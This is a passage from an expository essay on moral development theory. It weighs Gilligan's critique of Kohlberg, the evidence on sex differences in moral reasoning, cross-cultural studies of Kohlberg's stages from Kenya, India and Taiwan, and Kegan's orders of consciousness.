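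As Gilligan presents it in the article, this sequence is itself a stage order. Each level is supposed to be more complex than the one before and to correct its faults, and the three levels parallel Kohlberg's preconventional, conventional and postconventional levels. She calls nonviolence the most adequate guide to resolving moral conflicts. Gilligan objected that psychologists treat growing up as growing apart from other people, an objection critics could also make to Kegan's move to a self-authoring mind. But she didn't object to ranking forms of moral thought.

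Gilligan's evidence for the order of her three levels is much weaker than Kohlberg's evidence for the order of his stages. She compared different women at one time, so she couldn't show that any of them had passed through all three levels. She says that only longitudinal studies could confirm the sequence. Puka, a philosopher writing in Larrabee's collection, notes that the women in her account slip back as well as advance. He suggests that the levels are ways of coping with sexism. When a man dominates or abandons her, a woman can protect herself, try harder to please him, or give her own needs equal weight. The last may work best, but she could try them in any order. His suggestion fits the many interviews in which a lover has threatened to leave. Researchers would need to follow women through other kinds of decisions as well to choose between the two accounts.

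A version of Gilligan's complaint against Kohlberg can also be made against her own order of levels. Consider a woman who has thought hard about her faith and believes that she should give to others without weighing what she gives up. She still seems to belong at the second level, and Gilligan would presumably say that she hasn't yet recognized her own equal worth. That may be true, but Kohlberg could say much the same about Amy, that she hasn't yet recognized the priority of life over property.

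### Do women score lower?

When Gilligan wrote her article, many psychologists, including Kohlberg, thought that women scored lower than men in moral development. In 1969 he and a colleague described Stage 3 as typical of women and adequate for lives centred on personal relationships. Gilligan also cited a 1971 study she had written with Kohlberg and two others, in which high-school girls scored mostly at Stage 3 and boys more often at Stage 4.

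The psychologist Lawrence Walker tested this belief in 1984. He looked for all the studies that had used Kohlberg's interview and compared the sexes, and sorted them by the participants' age.

| Age group | Participants | Samples | Samples with a reported significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood and early adolescence | 2,879 | 41 | 6 (5 favouring girls) |
| Late adolescence and youth | 3,901 | 46 | 10 (most favouring males) |
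| Adulthood | 1,223 | 21 | 4 (all favouring men) |

Walker found that only eight of the 108 samples clearly favoured males. Some of these compared men who had careers with women who mostly didn't. In one, nearly all the men worked in business, management or the professions, and only 6 percent of the women had jobs. When he combined all the results, the small advantage for males was not statistically significant (p = .23). In the 1971 study that Gilligan cited, the average difference between boys and girls was 11 points on a scale where one stage equals 100 points.

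Diana Baumrind, a developmental psychologist at Berkeley, thought Walker had made it too hard to find a difference. She argued that only the adult samples matter, because the charge of bias is about who reaches the highest stages, not how fast children develop. Walker had combined the adults with everyone else. The test he used on several large samples also tends to miss real differences when many people have the same score, as they must on a scale with only a few stages. Walker acknowledged that when a study gave no figures, he assumed the sexes had scored exactly the same.

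One of the samples in which Walker found no sex difference was Baumrind's own, of 158 mothers and 145 fathers in the San Francisco Bay area, most of them well educated. When Baumrind reanalysed it with a more suitable test, the fathers scored significantly higher. About 65 percent of the fathers typically reasoned at a postconventional stage, compared with 51 percent of the mothers. The same number of mothers and fathers, 14 each, were at Stage 3, but more mothers than fathers were at Stage 4.

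The fathers also had more education, and the overall difference disappeared when Baumrind controlled for it. Walker would take this to mean that education explains the difference. Baumrind replied that a long education teaches people the values of the Western educated class, so if the scale rewards those values, comparing only equally educated people removes the bias one is looking for. This is a good argument, but it makes the scale look biased towards a class and a culture at least as much as towards a sex. Fathers scored higher among parents with a master's degree or more, while mothers scored higher among those with two years of college or less, though only six fathers had so little education.

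Baumrind's interviews were scored with Kohlberg's 1971 manual, which he later replaced, and Walker reports that scores from the original and current manuals correlate at only .39. Anne Colby, who led the work on the revised manual, said that the changes should stop scorers from underrating women who talk about love and relationships, which suggests that the earlier manuals had allowed it. Constance Holstein scored the same interviews by an older method and then by a newer one. The men's most common stage was 4 both times, but the women's rose from 3 to 4. Holstein's result weakens the claim that women are less mature and is good evidence that Kohlberg's early scorers mistook a way of talking for a stage.

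Rest found in a 1979 review that the sexes also rarely differed significantly on the Defining Issues Test. When later studies found a difference, it tended to favour women slightly. But the test's P-score counts only postconventional considerations. A woman or man who thinks the most important point about Heinz is that a loving husband would naturally steal for his wife gets no credit for it. Equal P-scores therefore can't show that the test treats care fairly.

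### Do women reason differently?

Gilligan's interviews couldn't show how women differ from men, because the abortion study included no men. Luria, a psychologist, complained that Gilligan combined very different groups of people and didn't explain how she had classified their answers. Greeno and Maccoby noticed that many women recognized themselves in the book and felt no need of further proof. They thought this was a reason for caution, since people also recognize themselves in stereotypes. In all 16 studies that asked people to rate their own empathy, women rated themselves higher than men did. Yet when researchers observed whether people helped someone in need, women were generally no more likely to help than men. Most of the helping studies involved strangers, so they don't show how people treat their friends and families.

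Gilligan replied that her argument was never statistical. She had wanted to show that psychologists were missing a way of thinking, which required only one clear example. This is a fair defence of her claim that the scale measures care incorrectly, but it can't support the claim that women think this way more often than men, which can only be tested by counting how often each does.

Nona Lyons, a colleague of Gilligan's, asked people to describe a moral conflict from their own lives, then counted how many of the considerations they mentioned concerned care and how many concerned justice. According to the philosophers Flanagan and Jackson, research of this kind found that most people mention both, but that for over two-thirds of people, at least three-quarters of their considerations are of one kind. Men more often favoured justice and women care. Another of Gilligan's colleagues, Kay Johnston,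 asked 60 children aged 11 and 15 to solve the problems in some of Aesop's fables. Both girls and boys could reason in either way and explain why one gave a better solution, but they differed in which they preferred.

Jaffee and Hyde (2000), in *Gender Differences in Moral Orientation*, combined the studies on this question in a meta-analysis. Women used care reasoning more (*d* = 0.28) and men used justice reasoning more (*d* = 0.19), where *d* is the gap between the two averages in standard deviations. Psychologists usually call a *d* of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen woman would use more care reasoning than a randomly chosen man about 58 times out of 100, and the man would use more justice reasoning about 55 times out of 100. Gilligan was therefore right about the direction of the difference, but a person's sex is a very weak predictor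 of how they will reason.

The size of the gap varied from study to study, and the study features that Jaffee and Hyde examined explained only 16 percent of this variation for care and 17 percent for justice. The kind of problem people discuss probably matters. Flanagan and Jackson report that the Heinz dilemma draws mostly justice answers from both sexes, while stories about attachment draw more care answers from both. If women more often choose to discuss a family conflict and men a work conflict, some of the gap would come from the topic rather than from how they reason about it.

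*Gender Differences in Moral Sensitivity* (2011), a meta-analysis of 19 studies, found that women were better on average at noticing that a situation raises a moral issue, with an effect size of 0.25. This gap is similar in size to the one in care reasoning. Differences in education didn't explain why the results varied. Noticing a moral issue isn't the same as reasoning about it in terms of care, but the similar result makes it less likely that the gap in care reasoning is just a product of how Gilligan's colleagues scored their interviews.

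### Kohlberg's reply, and the worry about treating women alike

Kohlberg agreed that care belongs within the moral domain. In a 1983 response to critics, written with Levine and Hewer, he connected it mainly with special obligations to family, friends and members of one's group, which he thought go beyond justice but presuppose it. For instance, a mother may do more for her own son than for his classmates, but she may not take their lunches to feed him. Kohlberg therefore didn't accept that care and justice were two separate paths of development. Walker adds in Kohlberg's defence that people who reason from principles can still pay close attention to the particular case, and he gives Mother Teresa as an example.

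Gilligan's third level gives Kohlberg some support. A woman reaches it by claiming for herself the care she thinks she owes others, which Gilligan describes as recognizing that everyone has an equal right to care. That step is hard to explain without an idea of fairness. Gilligan wouldn't have to deny this, because she thought mature people of both sexes combine the two outlooks. In her account, women tend to start from responsibility and learn to include their own rights, while men tend to start from rights and learn that leaving people alone isn't always enough.

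Gilligan and Kohlberg still disagreed about how to rank someone like Amy, who hasn't got that far. But once Kohlberg limited his theory to justice, a low score no longer meant that her moral thinking as a whole was less mature. He thereby conceded most of what Gilligan needed for her claim about the scale, though he never accepted her account of care.

Flanagan and Jackson think that Gilligan and Kohlberg both made the choice between justice and care look starker than it is. Gilligan compared the two orientations to a picture that one can see as a vase or as two faces, but not as both at once. Flanagan and Jackson reply that people can take their time over a moral problem and combine different considerations. For example, someone can think that Heinz should steal the drug because the woman is his wife, and also that she should have it because anyone's life matters more than the druggist's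 profit. They also doubt that two orientations are enough, since courage and moderation don't fit easily under either.

Other critics thought Gilligan had made women sound too much alike. The philosopher Nicholson objected that she had listened mainly to white, middle-class women. The anthropologist Stack studied black Americans who had moved back to the rural South, and found that men and women shared a morality in which they attended closely to people's circumstances, much as in Gilligan's care orientation. If Stack was right, a community's history may have more to do with this outlook than a person's sex does. Several feminists also saw a political danger, because men have long praised women for their selflessness while leaving them to do the unpaid work. Luria asked whether women had anything to gain from a new "cult of true womanhood".

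Gilligan answered that she had called her book *In a Different Voice*, not "In a Woman's Voice", and that she identified the voice by its theme. She later wrote that not all women focus on care, although in the advantaged groups researchers had studied, most people who did were women. Her 1977 article is less careful and repeatedly describes a "feminine voice". The more cautious version fits the evidence better. It also extends her criticism to the treatment of men, because a scale that undervalues care will underrate many of them too.

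## The objection that moral stages are Western, and the cross-cultural evidence

Baumrind's figures suggested that Kohlberg's scale favours people with a long Western education at least as much as it favours men. Other critics had already made a similar charge about whole cultures. In 1974 Elizabeth Simpson subtitled an article on moral development research "a case study of scientific cultural bias", and in the 1980s the anthropologist Richard Shweder supported the charge with fieldwork in India. Kohlberg based his stages on interviews with American males, but the dispute is mostly about the upper stages. Harkness, Edwards and Super (1981) observe in *Social Roles and Moral Reasoning* that this kind of criticism threatens the upper stages in a way it doesn't threaten the lower ones.

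### Rights before relationships

Kohlberg defined Stage 5 by the outlook of a rational individual who is aware of rights "prior to social attachments and contracts", and he once described it as the official morality of the American government. Someone with this outlook sees herself first as an individual, then asks which laws and relationships she would agree to. Liberal philosophers often reason this way. Many other people see themselves first as daughters, villagers or creatures of God, and believe their duties come with that position. Those who reason from family duties tend to score at Stage 3, which is defined by living up to what others expect. Reasoning from communal or religious duties suggests Stage 4, where Crain places a believer in a biblical right to life.

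Kohlberg's scorers ignored people's verdicts, so his theory could allow for cultures reaching different ones. The objection is that people who start from different premises can reason as carefully as anyone at Stage 5 and still score lower because of those premises. They could reach Stage 5 only by giving up their premises.

The psychologist Dora Shu-fang Dien put this objection in Confucian terms in 1982. She argued that Kohlberg pictures a person as an autonomous being who makes free choices and is responsible for them. Confucians picture a person as part of an ordered universe, born with a moral sense whose purpose is to keep relationships in harmony. When people's claims conflict, Confucians prefer to reconcile the parties and decide together, while Kohlberg asks one person to work out whose claim should win. The Heinz dilemma rules out the Confucian approach because the druggist has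 already refused to bargain.

Confucians also have a reasoned case for putting family first. In the *Analects*, a governor praises a man who testified that his own father had stolen a sheep. Confucius answers that where he comes from, fathers and sons cover for each other, and that this is what it means to be upright. Confucians generally hold that people learn to be humane within the family and then extend that concern to others, so a son who betrays his father damages the source of his concern for everyone else. This is disputable, but it is a general claim about how people become good and has little to do with wanting the father's approval. Someone who heard only "because he's my father" would miss this reasoning and think of Stage 3.

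Benjamin Lee tried a modern version of the problem in Taiwan in the 1970s, asking whether a filial son should testify against a father who is spying for the communists. Edwards (1985) writes in *Rationality, Culture, and the Construction of "Ethical Discourse"* that Lee chose this dilemma because the Chinese had argued for centuries about acts that benefit one's parents but violate some other important value. People of different ages and levels of education gave him thoughtful answers.

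### Twelve men in a Kenyan village

Harkness and colleagues studied moral reasoning in Kokwet, a Kipsigis community of 54 households in western Kenya that farms and keeps cattle. Residents settle most disputes at neighbourhood meetings, which aim mainly to restore peace between the parties. They rely on a few senior men whom they trust to speak the truth tactfully. The researchers used local versions of Kohlberg's dilemmas to interview six of these leaders and six men of similar age, education, religion and wealth whom people seldom asked for help. In one dilemma, a father promises to let his son keep some money the son earned, then asks him for it.

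The leaders scored higher. Scores ran from 257 to 321, where 300 corresponds to Stage 3. The men whom the others most often named as the most respected and honest tended to score highest (a correlation of .72), while years of schooling had almost no correlation with scores (−.02). These figures are rough, since there were only 12 men. But Edwards reports a similar result from Papua New Guinea, where Tietjen and Walker interviewed 22 men and found that the leaders reasoned more at Stage 3 and the others more at Stage 2. At least around Stages 2 and 3, Kohlberg's scale measures a difference that people in two distant places recognized for themselves, which would be surprising if the stages were only American ideals.

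Nobody in Kokwet reasoned at Stage 5, and only four of the men used any Stage 4 reasoning. Their answers show moral thinking there at its best. One leader thought a father can tell that an order is fair if his children don't refuse it. The oldest, aged 75, said he would ask his son to buy a ploughing ox with the money "to see whether his heart is straight", and would let him spend his earnings as he liked the next time. The leaders believed that a man deserves authority only while he is reasonable and works for everyone's good, and that people who live together should help each other without keeping track of who owes what. A nonleader thought the boy should hand over the money because his father was "a big person".

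All 12 men also thought it worse to steal from a shop than to trick an old man out of the same sum. This makes sense where everybody knows everybody, because the neighbours can eventually press a cheat to repay, while theft breaks the trust they all depend on. Harkness and colleagues conclude that conventional reasoning suits a small, stable community. Stages 5 and 6, they argue, presuppose a code of law, formal courts and a government distinct from the people who run it. On their view, Western thinkers abstracted these stages from institutions that manage large, mixed populations, and villagers without such institutions don't need these stages.

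A defender of Kohlberg could point to another remark by one of the leaders, who recalled that cattle raids on the Kisii, the Luo and the Masai used to be blessed, whereas it is a sin to steal from anyone with whom you have shared food. That rule doesn't protect a Luo family. Kohlberg wanted postconventional reasoning for cases like this, in which a group's own rules permit it to harm outsiders, so the critics can't dismiss everything above Stage 4 as a Western preference. Still, a Kipsigis elder could come to condemn the raids by including more people among those with whom one ought to eat, without starting to think of himself as an individual with rights prior to his attachments.

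It also matters that the researchers interviewed only men. A wife or a younger son in Kokwet might have described a father's authority differently.

### What held across cultures and what did not

In 1985, John Snarey reviewed some 45 studies that had used Kohlberg's interview in 27 countries. The findings generally supported the order of the early stages. Snarey and Samuelson report that the first four stages appear in virtually all cultural groups, and Edwards, who reviewed the same research as a sympathetic critic, thinks the first three or four capture something not specific to any culture. Boyes and Walker (1988), in *Implications of Cultural Diversity for the Universality Claims of Kohlberg's Theory*, also conclude that the available data meet the criteria for a strict stage model in all cultures.

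As in Chicago, the best evidence that moral stages come in order comes from following the same people over time. Snarey, Reimer and Kohlberg's *Israeli Moral Development Study, 1969-1978* followed adolescents of both sexes on an Israeli kibbutz, a collective settlement whose members share property and work. Such studies are much rarer than comparisons of different age groups.

John Gibbs and colleagues, including Snarey, updated the review in 2007 with 75 studies from 23 countries. They again found that people move from reasoning about punishment and exchange to reasoning about relationships and society. Most of the newer studies used a questionnaire that Gibbs helped design, which asks people why it is important to keep promises, tell the truth and so on. Different methods gave similar results for the order of the early stages. But the questionnaire has no score above Stage 4, so most of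 the newer studies can't show whether people reach the disputed higher stages.

Sachdeva, Singh and Medin (2011) report in *Culture and the quest for universal principles in moral reasoning* that Snarey found no postconventional reasoning in any of the eight tribal or village societies in his review. Snarey and Samuelson add that it appears to some degree in all complex societies with elaborate education systems, such as India, Japan and Taiwan. The main division is therefore between villages and large societies with schools and courts. This fits the explanation by Harkness and colleagues better than the simpler charge that Stage 5 is Western.

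A single country can contain both kinds of setting. For *Societal complexity and moral development*, Edwards (1975) interviewed 52 students at the University of Nairobi and 58 adults from seven Kenyan communities. Harkness and colleagues cite this as one of several studies, from Turkey to the Bahamas, in which even Stage 4 wasn't the main way adults in small traditional communities reasoned.

Villagers might score low because they aren't used to discussing invented problems with a stranger. Shweder suspected something similar. He thought interviews capture only what people can put into words, so he preferred to study the moral knowledge implicit in how they live. Edwards disagrees because in Kenya she found people of all ages and backgrounds eager to talk about a dilemma written for them. In the dilemma, Daniel went to secondary school because his brother paid the fees. Years later the brother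 is injured and can't work, and Daniel's parents tell him to pay for his nephew's schooling, but he can't afford to send both the nephew and his own son. People said the question was very hard and asked for time to think. Several answered with a proverb that says if sparks from the fire land on you and on the baby you are holding, you should brush them off yourself first.

Kohlberg's most famous dilemma doesn't involve a conflict between duties to different relatives. A person can reason well about what a man owes his brother, his parents and his son without ever ranking life above property, but an interview that uses only Kohlberg's stories gives them little chance to show that reasoning.

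### How a principled answer can score as conventional

Even the right dilemma is of limited use if the scorer doesn't recognize a good answer. Kohlberg's scorers compared what a person said with the manual's list of typical judgments for each stage and looked for the closest matches. Kohlberg's team had taken those examples from American boys. If someone argues from a principle that none of those boys used, the manual has no Stage 5 example to match it, and the scorer is likely to choose whatever sounds similar at a lower stage.

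Edwards reports that in the kibbutz interviews, scorers first put some members' collectivist arguments at Stage 4 and later came to understand them as fully postconventional. Suppose a member says that Heinz should take the drug because a community ought to own its medicines in common, and that a society that lets one man withhold them is badly arranged. The member talks about the community, as people at Stage 4 do, but he is judging his society's rules by an ideal and would say the same if the rules were different.

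Snarey reviewed answers from several cultures that earlier researchers had found hard to score, leaving out those that were merely incomplete. Most of the difficult answers resembled the examples for one stage but seemed to come from the outlook of the next stage up. This problem affected Stages 3 to 5, while scorers easily recognized Stages 1 and 2 in every culture. Such mistakes could not easily have produced the order of the early stages, but they would lower the scores of thoughtful adults outside the West and so exaggerate the gap at the highest stages.

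Sachdeva and colleagues describe a study by Gielen and Kelly in which Buddhist monks from Ladakh, in northern India, scored lower than laypeople. Gielen and Kelly concluded that Kohlberg's theory couldn't deal adequately with principles of cooperation and nonviolence. The monks may have little practice with conflicts over rights and reason about them less well, but it would be odd if a life of moral discipline left them less mature than their neighbours. In another Indian study, Vasudev found people arguing from the unity of all life, including animals and plants. Kohlberg's test of changing places doesn't help to judge that argument, because it doesn't settle who counts as a party.

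In Taiwan, Lei and Cheng found that people's scores could change with whether they reasoned as a son or as a father. This fits poorly with the claim that stages are structured wholes. The change would be expected if people think that sons and fathers have different duties and different reasons for them.

Snarey and Samuelson, who admire Kohlberg, concede much of the critics' case by accepting that research outside the West and among American minorities has found genuine ethical principles missing from his theory and manual. Edwards thinks this can be corrected, because Kohlberg's team built the definitions from interviews and could add examples from elsewhere with the help of anthropologists. That would probably work for the kibbutz, whose members argued from equality. It is less clear how to score someone who reasons subtly from a sacred duty, because someone writing the example would first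 have to decide whether that duty counts as a principle, which is the point in dispute.

Missing examples cannot explain the whole gap either. Harkness and colleagues told their scorers what Kipsigis expressions meant. For instance, a man who says that a father "must educate" his son is talking about school fees, not moral guidance. The scorers still found no Stage 5. They may have understood every phrase but missed a principle, or the elders may never have needed to judge their whole social order from outside.

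### Widows, haircuts and wedding rings

Shweder thought the difference between cultures went deeper than scoring, to what people count as a moral matter. *Culture and moral development* (Shweder, 2012) describes a study he did with Manamohan Mahapatra and Joan Miller, first published in 1987. They interviewed adults and children aged 5 to 13 in Bhubaneswar, a Hindu temple town in the Indian state of Orissa, and in Hyde Park, the neighbourhood around the University of Chicago. In Bhubaneswar they talked to both Brahman and "Untouchable" families.

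The researchers listed acts that break a social rule and asked people how wrong each one was, and whether it would still be wrong in a society that allowed it. Some of the acts, such as a widow eating fish or an eldest son having his hair cut the day after his father's death, would hardly trouble anyone in Chicago. People in Bhubaneswar thought both were seriously wrong, and didn't think a change of custom could make them right. Sachdeva and colleagues report Shweder's conclusion that no rule in the town was merely conventional. If Shweder is right, Kohlberg's label "conventional" misdescribes these people, who believe they are following a moral order that no society made up.

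That same year, the psychologist Elliot Turiel and two colleagues replied that Shweder had overlooked the townspeople's factual beliefs. If a widow who eats fish offends her dead husband's spirit, she is harming someone. A Chicagoan who believed that might condemn her too, so the two groups could share a principle against harm and disagree only about what happens to the dead.

Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues tested this in 1993 with stories about acts that were offensive but apparently harmless, such as a woman cleaning her toilet with the national flag. They questioned richer and poorer people in two Brazilian cities and in Philadelphia. According to Sachdeva and colleagues, in both countries the poorer participants thought the disrespectful acts were as morally bad as harmful ones, while the richer participants didn't see the disrespectful acts as moral violations. This counts against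 Turiel's explanation, at least as a complete one. It also counts against dividing the world into the West and the rest, because poorer Philadelphians judged the flag story more as poorer Brazilians did than as richer Philadelphians did.

Joan Miller later compared Indian and American views of what people owe each other. In a scenario from her 1992 study with David Bersoff, a man is taking the rings to his best friend's wedding when someone steals his wallet. He can get there in time only by taking a train ticket from a stranger's coat. Most of the Indian participants thought he should put his duty to his friend first, while most of the Americans thought he shouldn't steal. The Indians were also more likely than the Americans to see helping a friend as a moral duty rather than a personal decision.

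These are differences in verdicts, so they don't show that Kohlberg's scorers would have marked the Indians unfairly. But in 1998 Miller and Bersoff asked whether people have less of a duty to help someone they don't like. Americans thought disliking the person reduced the duty, but it made little difference to Indians. Stage 3 combines duty with affection, whereas the Indian participants apparently separated them and thought a brother should be helped whether or not one likes him.

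### The order may be universal even if few people complete it

Kohlberg's main reply was that he claimed only that people everywhere pass through the stages in the same order, not that everyone reaches the highest ones. Similarly, the fact that nobody learns algebra in some places doesn't refute the claim that children learn to count before they learn algebra. Sonnert and Commons defend the theory in this way, citing data from over 30 societies in which the order is the same and only the highest stage people reach varies. Kohlberg also denied that average scores show one culture to be morally superior to another.

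The reply answers the claim that village studies refute the order of the stages, because a village with no one at Stage 5 can't contain anyone who reached it out of order. For the same reason, the village can't provide evidence that Stage 5 comes next. The comparison with algebra helps only if postconventional reasoning solves problems that the villagers have and can't otherwise solve. Cattle raids may be one such problem, but for most disputes in Kokwet, the elders' way of restoring peace seems at least as useful as a theory of individual rights.

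Gibbs proposed a more modest version of the theory. He counts Stages 1 and 2 as immature and Stages 3 and 4 as mature, and regards Stages 5 and 6 as philosophical reflection on morality, which depends more on education and culture than on growing up. Edwards reports that Kohlberg came to accept something similar about development beyond Stage 5. On Gibbs's view, the leaders of Kokwet are morally mature adults who haven't taken up moral philosophy. His version fits the cross-cultural evidence better than Kohlberg's original theory, but it no longer ranks Stages 5 and 6 as more mature than Stages 3 and 4, which is the part of the order Kohlberg most wanted to defend.

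### What three-year-olds know

Turiel defended the universality of morality in a way that also challenged Kohlberg. He distinguished moral rules, which concern harm, rights and justice, from conventions, such as hanging up one's coat or not chewing gum in class. He found that children as young as three make this distinction. A child will typically say that chewing gum would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting another child would be wrong even then. Turiel thinks children work this out for themselves, by imagining how it would feel to be hit.

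If Turiel is right, some of morality doesn't come from Western schooling or any other culture's instruction, and Kohlberg was wrong to think children must pass through a conventional stage to reach it. In *Neo-Kohlbergian Approach to Morality Research*, Rest and his colleagues reject Turiel's separate domains and keep a single sequence. The two views may be easier to reconcile than this suggests, because a child can know that hitting is wrong whatever the teacher says without knowing how to criticize a legal system.

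Tests of Turiel's distinction in other countries, which Sachdeva and colleagues review, have had mixed results. Children in Hong Kong and Korea rated moral violations as more serious than breaches of convention, but learned to tell them apart later than American children did. Colombian children thought both kinds of rule depended equally on authority, perhaps because the study took place in a school where they could be punished for breaking either. Nisan compared secular Jewish children in Israel with children from traditional Arab villages. The secular children thought a moral violation was less bad if the law permitted it, and the village children condemned breaches of convention even when they were allowed in the story.

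Edwards examined observers' records of Luo children aged 2 to 12 in Oyugis, Kenya, and found that they and their parents treated etiquette and the duties of age and sex as moral matters. She concludes that children learn partly from adults which rules are moral. But she also found the children arguing like "little lawyers". In one scene, a girl of ten canes a boy of five for blocking his brother's way, and he protests that he has just carried a baby from another house for her. His eight-year-old sister advises him never to help the girl again if she can't remember what he did. These children could see that the girl owed him something without being taught American ideas of fairness.

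Turiel and Cecilia Wainryb also object that Shweder's approach makes a culture sound as if its members agreed. They interviewed Druze villagers in Israel, where fathers and husbands have a lot of authority, and found that many women thought the men's control over them was unfair. A researcher who took the community's official norms as everyone's morality would have missed these women's objections. So some people outside the West also object to traditional duties as unfair, though this doesn't answer the charge that Stage 5 is biased.

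### Several paths from a common start

Shweder later sorted moral reasons into three kinds, which he called ethics. Reasons of autonomy concern harm, rights and what individuals want. Reasons of community concern duties to family and other groups, and reasons of divinity concern the sacred, purity and the will of God. People in any culture can use all three, but Kohlberg's highest stages are mainly about autonomy.

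The psychologist Jensen thinks that people share a moral starting point and diverge as they grow up, depending on their culture. She proposes a typical path of development for each of these ethics, rather than a single sequence of stages. Children everywhere use reasons of autonomy early and keep using them about as much in adulthood, although the particular reasons change. Reasons of community become more common with age, as people's concern widens from the family to larger groups. Reasons of divinity vary most. Religious children may begin to use them in adolescence where people think of God as an abstract and all-knowing being, or much earlier where the sacred is part of daily washing, cooking and eating.

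Jensen's account explains why young children in different countries sound more alike than their parents do, and it can accommodate the monk and the temple-town widow. It is also harder to refute than Kohlberg's theory, because a researcher can often attribute an unexpected path to culture. It does make the testable prediction that the moral reasoning of two communities will differ more among adults than among children, but it doesn't rank the adults of one community above those of the other. A devout woman in Bhubaneswar and a secular lawyer in Hyde Park may both reason better than they did at six, without either having reached a later stage than the other.

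## Kegan and other theories of adult development

By the 1980s Kohlberg claimed to rank only reasoning about justice. Robert Kegan's theory is much broader, covering how adults understand themselves, their relationships and their work as well as right and wrong, so it could apply to a parent choosing between discipline and curiosity. Kegan set it out in *The Evolving Self* (1982) and revised it in *In Over Our Heads* (1994), where he argued that most adults' way of thinking does not fully equip them for the demands of modern life.

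### From subject to object

Kegan says that people are subject to anything that shapes how they see things and that they cannot examine. It becomes an object once they can examine it, take responsibility for it and decide what to do about it. A man who grew up where polite guests refuse food the first time will think a visitor rude for accepting straight away. After a few years abroad, he may notice that he was applying a local rule, and then he can choose when to follow it. Lahey and Kegan (2009), in *From Subject to Object*, say that each new way of knowing lets people look at what they could previously only look through.

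People make small changes of this kind all the time. Kegan counts a change as a new stage, or "order of consciousness", only when a person's whole way of making sense of things becomes an object. He numbers the orders from 0 to 5, and adults use orders 2 to 5.

| Order | Form of mind | What the person is subject to | What the person can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Instrumental | Their own needs and interests | Their impulses |
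| 3 | Socialized | Relationships and other people's expectations | Their needs and interests |
| 4 | Self-authoring | A value system they have made their own | Relationships and expectations |
| 5 | Self-transforming | The process of making and remaking such systems | Their own value system |

The old way of thinking becomes an object instead of disappearing, so the theory includes hierarchical integration. For example, an adult with a self-authoring mind can still care a lot about what friends expect.

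*Meaning-Making in the Learning and Teaching Process* (Ignelzi, 2000) illustrates Kegan's third and fourth orders with two people who had studied theories of counselling. Mike calls himself a Rogerian, after the psychologist Carl Rogers, and feels that the theory has become part of him. Amanda could never subscribe to a single theory. She compares each one with her own experience and keeps what fits. Ignelzi places Mike at the third order and Amanda at the fourth. But a committed Rogerian who had weighed the objections could be at the fourth order too, and a student might mix theories only because everyone in her program did.

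### A friend asks for a lie

Suppose Ruth told her manager she was ill, then went to a concert. She asks her friend Ana, who works in the same office, to say she looked after Ruth that day.

With a socialized mind, Ana feels that a good friend would help, and she may agree without seeing that she has a choice. If the manager trusts her too, she is torn, because she would feel like a bad friend if she refused and a bad employee if she lied. She has no standard of her own for choosing between these expectations, so she will probably side with whoever would be more hurt or is in the room. She could also refuse, perhaps because her mother would be ashamed of her if she lied.

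With a self-authoring mind, Ana has the same feelings but doesn't let them settle the question. She may have decided long ago that she won't deceive people who rely on her. She refuses and offers to go with Ruth to talk to the manager. She is sorry that Ruth is upset but doesn't conclude that she herself has done wrong. Someone else with a self-authoring mind might tell the lie, having decided that loyalty to friends matters more than an employer's rules about sick days.

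With a self-transforming mind, Ana has a principle about honesty but also wonders what it leaves out. She may notice that it mostly keeps her conscience clear, and that it is easier to follow for someone who isn't afraid of losing her job. So she asks Ruth why she couldn't request the day off, and is willing to change her principle depending on the answer. She may still refuse to lie. Kegan told What Is Emerging that people with this form of mind see their own system as inevitably partial, because it tends to preserve itself.

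Kegan ranks ways of holding a value, not the values themselves, so Ana could lie or refuse at any of these orders. A parent might value discipline because the grandparents expect it, then come to value curiosity because new friends do. Kegan's theory can explain why this change isn't growth, since the parent relies on a socialized mind both times. But it doesn't show that curiosity is wiser than discipline, because a parent could hold either value at the third, fourth or fifth order.

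### The Subject-Object Interview

Kegan and his colleagues use the Subject-Object Interview, which takes 60 to 90 minutes, to find out which form of mind a person uses. The interviewer shows cards with prompts such as "angry", "torn", "success" and "loss", and the person chooses which recent experiences to talk about. In *Using the Subject-Object Interview to Promote and Assess Self-Authorship*, Berger lists typical follow-up questions, such as what was hardest about the experience and what was most at risk. People retain their earlier abilities, so someone with a self-authoring mind will often sound socialized at first. The interviewer keeps asking questions to find the most complex thinking the person can do.

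A trained scorer then reads the transcript for its structure and ignores its content. If a man describes a quarrel with his boss, the scorer looks at whose perspectives he can take and what he holds himself responsible for, not at whether he was right. The scorer can place him at one of the five orders or at one of four steps between each order and the next, which makes 21 possible scores.

One of Berger's cases shows how hard it is to separate structure from content. Jan, a senior executive, was furious with employees who phoned their doctors or nannies during working hours. She had learned what loyalty meant from a mentor 30 years earlier. Berger concluded that Jan had absorbed this idea from outside, and helped her write a more inclusive definition of her own. Berger may well have been right about Jan, but Jan could also have examined her mentor's strict idea of loyalty and decided to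 keep it, which would have been just as self-authored. A coach who expects growth to produce a more tolerant view may not notice that possibility. In *Psychological Development in Adulthood and Coaching*, Bachkirova reports Kegan's own warning that clients need protection from a practitioner's hopes for their future.

Bachkirova also notes that verbal fluency, education and social background can affect scores on these measures. The measures would be seriously flawed if a reflective farmer scored below a talkative graduate because the farmer had less practice describing his thoughts.

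### How many adults reach each order

In 1994 Kegan estimated that between half and two-thirds of adults had not fully reached the fourth order. David Chapman's website Vividness gives a rough breakdown of the American studies from that period. About a third of adults were at the third order, with a few below it. Another third were between the third and fourth orders, and a third were at the fourth. About 5 percent had developed further.

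Integral Life's *In Over Our Heads* describes two sets of studies, each with several hundred people. In each set, 58 percent fell below the fourth order. One set used Kegan's interview and the other used a test by the psychologist Jane Loevinger. The matching percentages are limited evidence of agreement, because the two tests could place different people below the fourth order. To show that the tests measure the same thing, researchers would have to give both to the same people.

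Kegan and his colleagues also interviewed a group of graduate students every year for four years. Most began at the third order or between the third and fourth, and most ended between the two or at the fourth. Since the researchers followed the same people, this is fairly good evidence for the direction of change. But graduate school may have contributed to the change. According to Ignelzi, Kegan found that college teachers expect things such as critical thinking and setting one's own goals, and these expectations are close to a description of the fourth order. The students may have learned to think this way, or partly learned to talk as their teachers wanted.

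Kegan, Broderick and colleagues (2002), in *Toward a New Pluralism in ABE/ESOL Programs*, studied 41 adults in basic education and English-language programs and found that some ways of knowing can change significantly within about a year. This makes it less likely that only graduate students develop in this way. The speed is a little surprising, since theorists usually expect a change of order to take several years.

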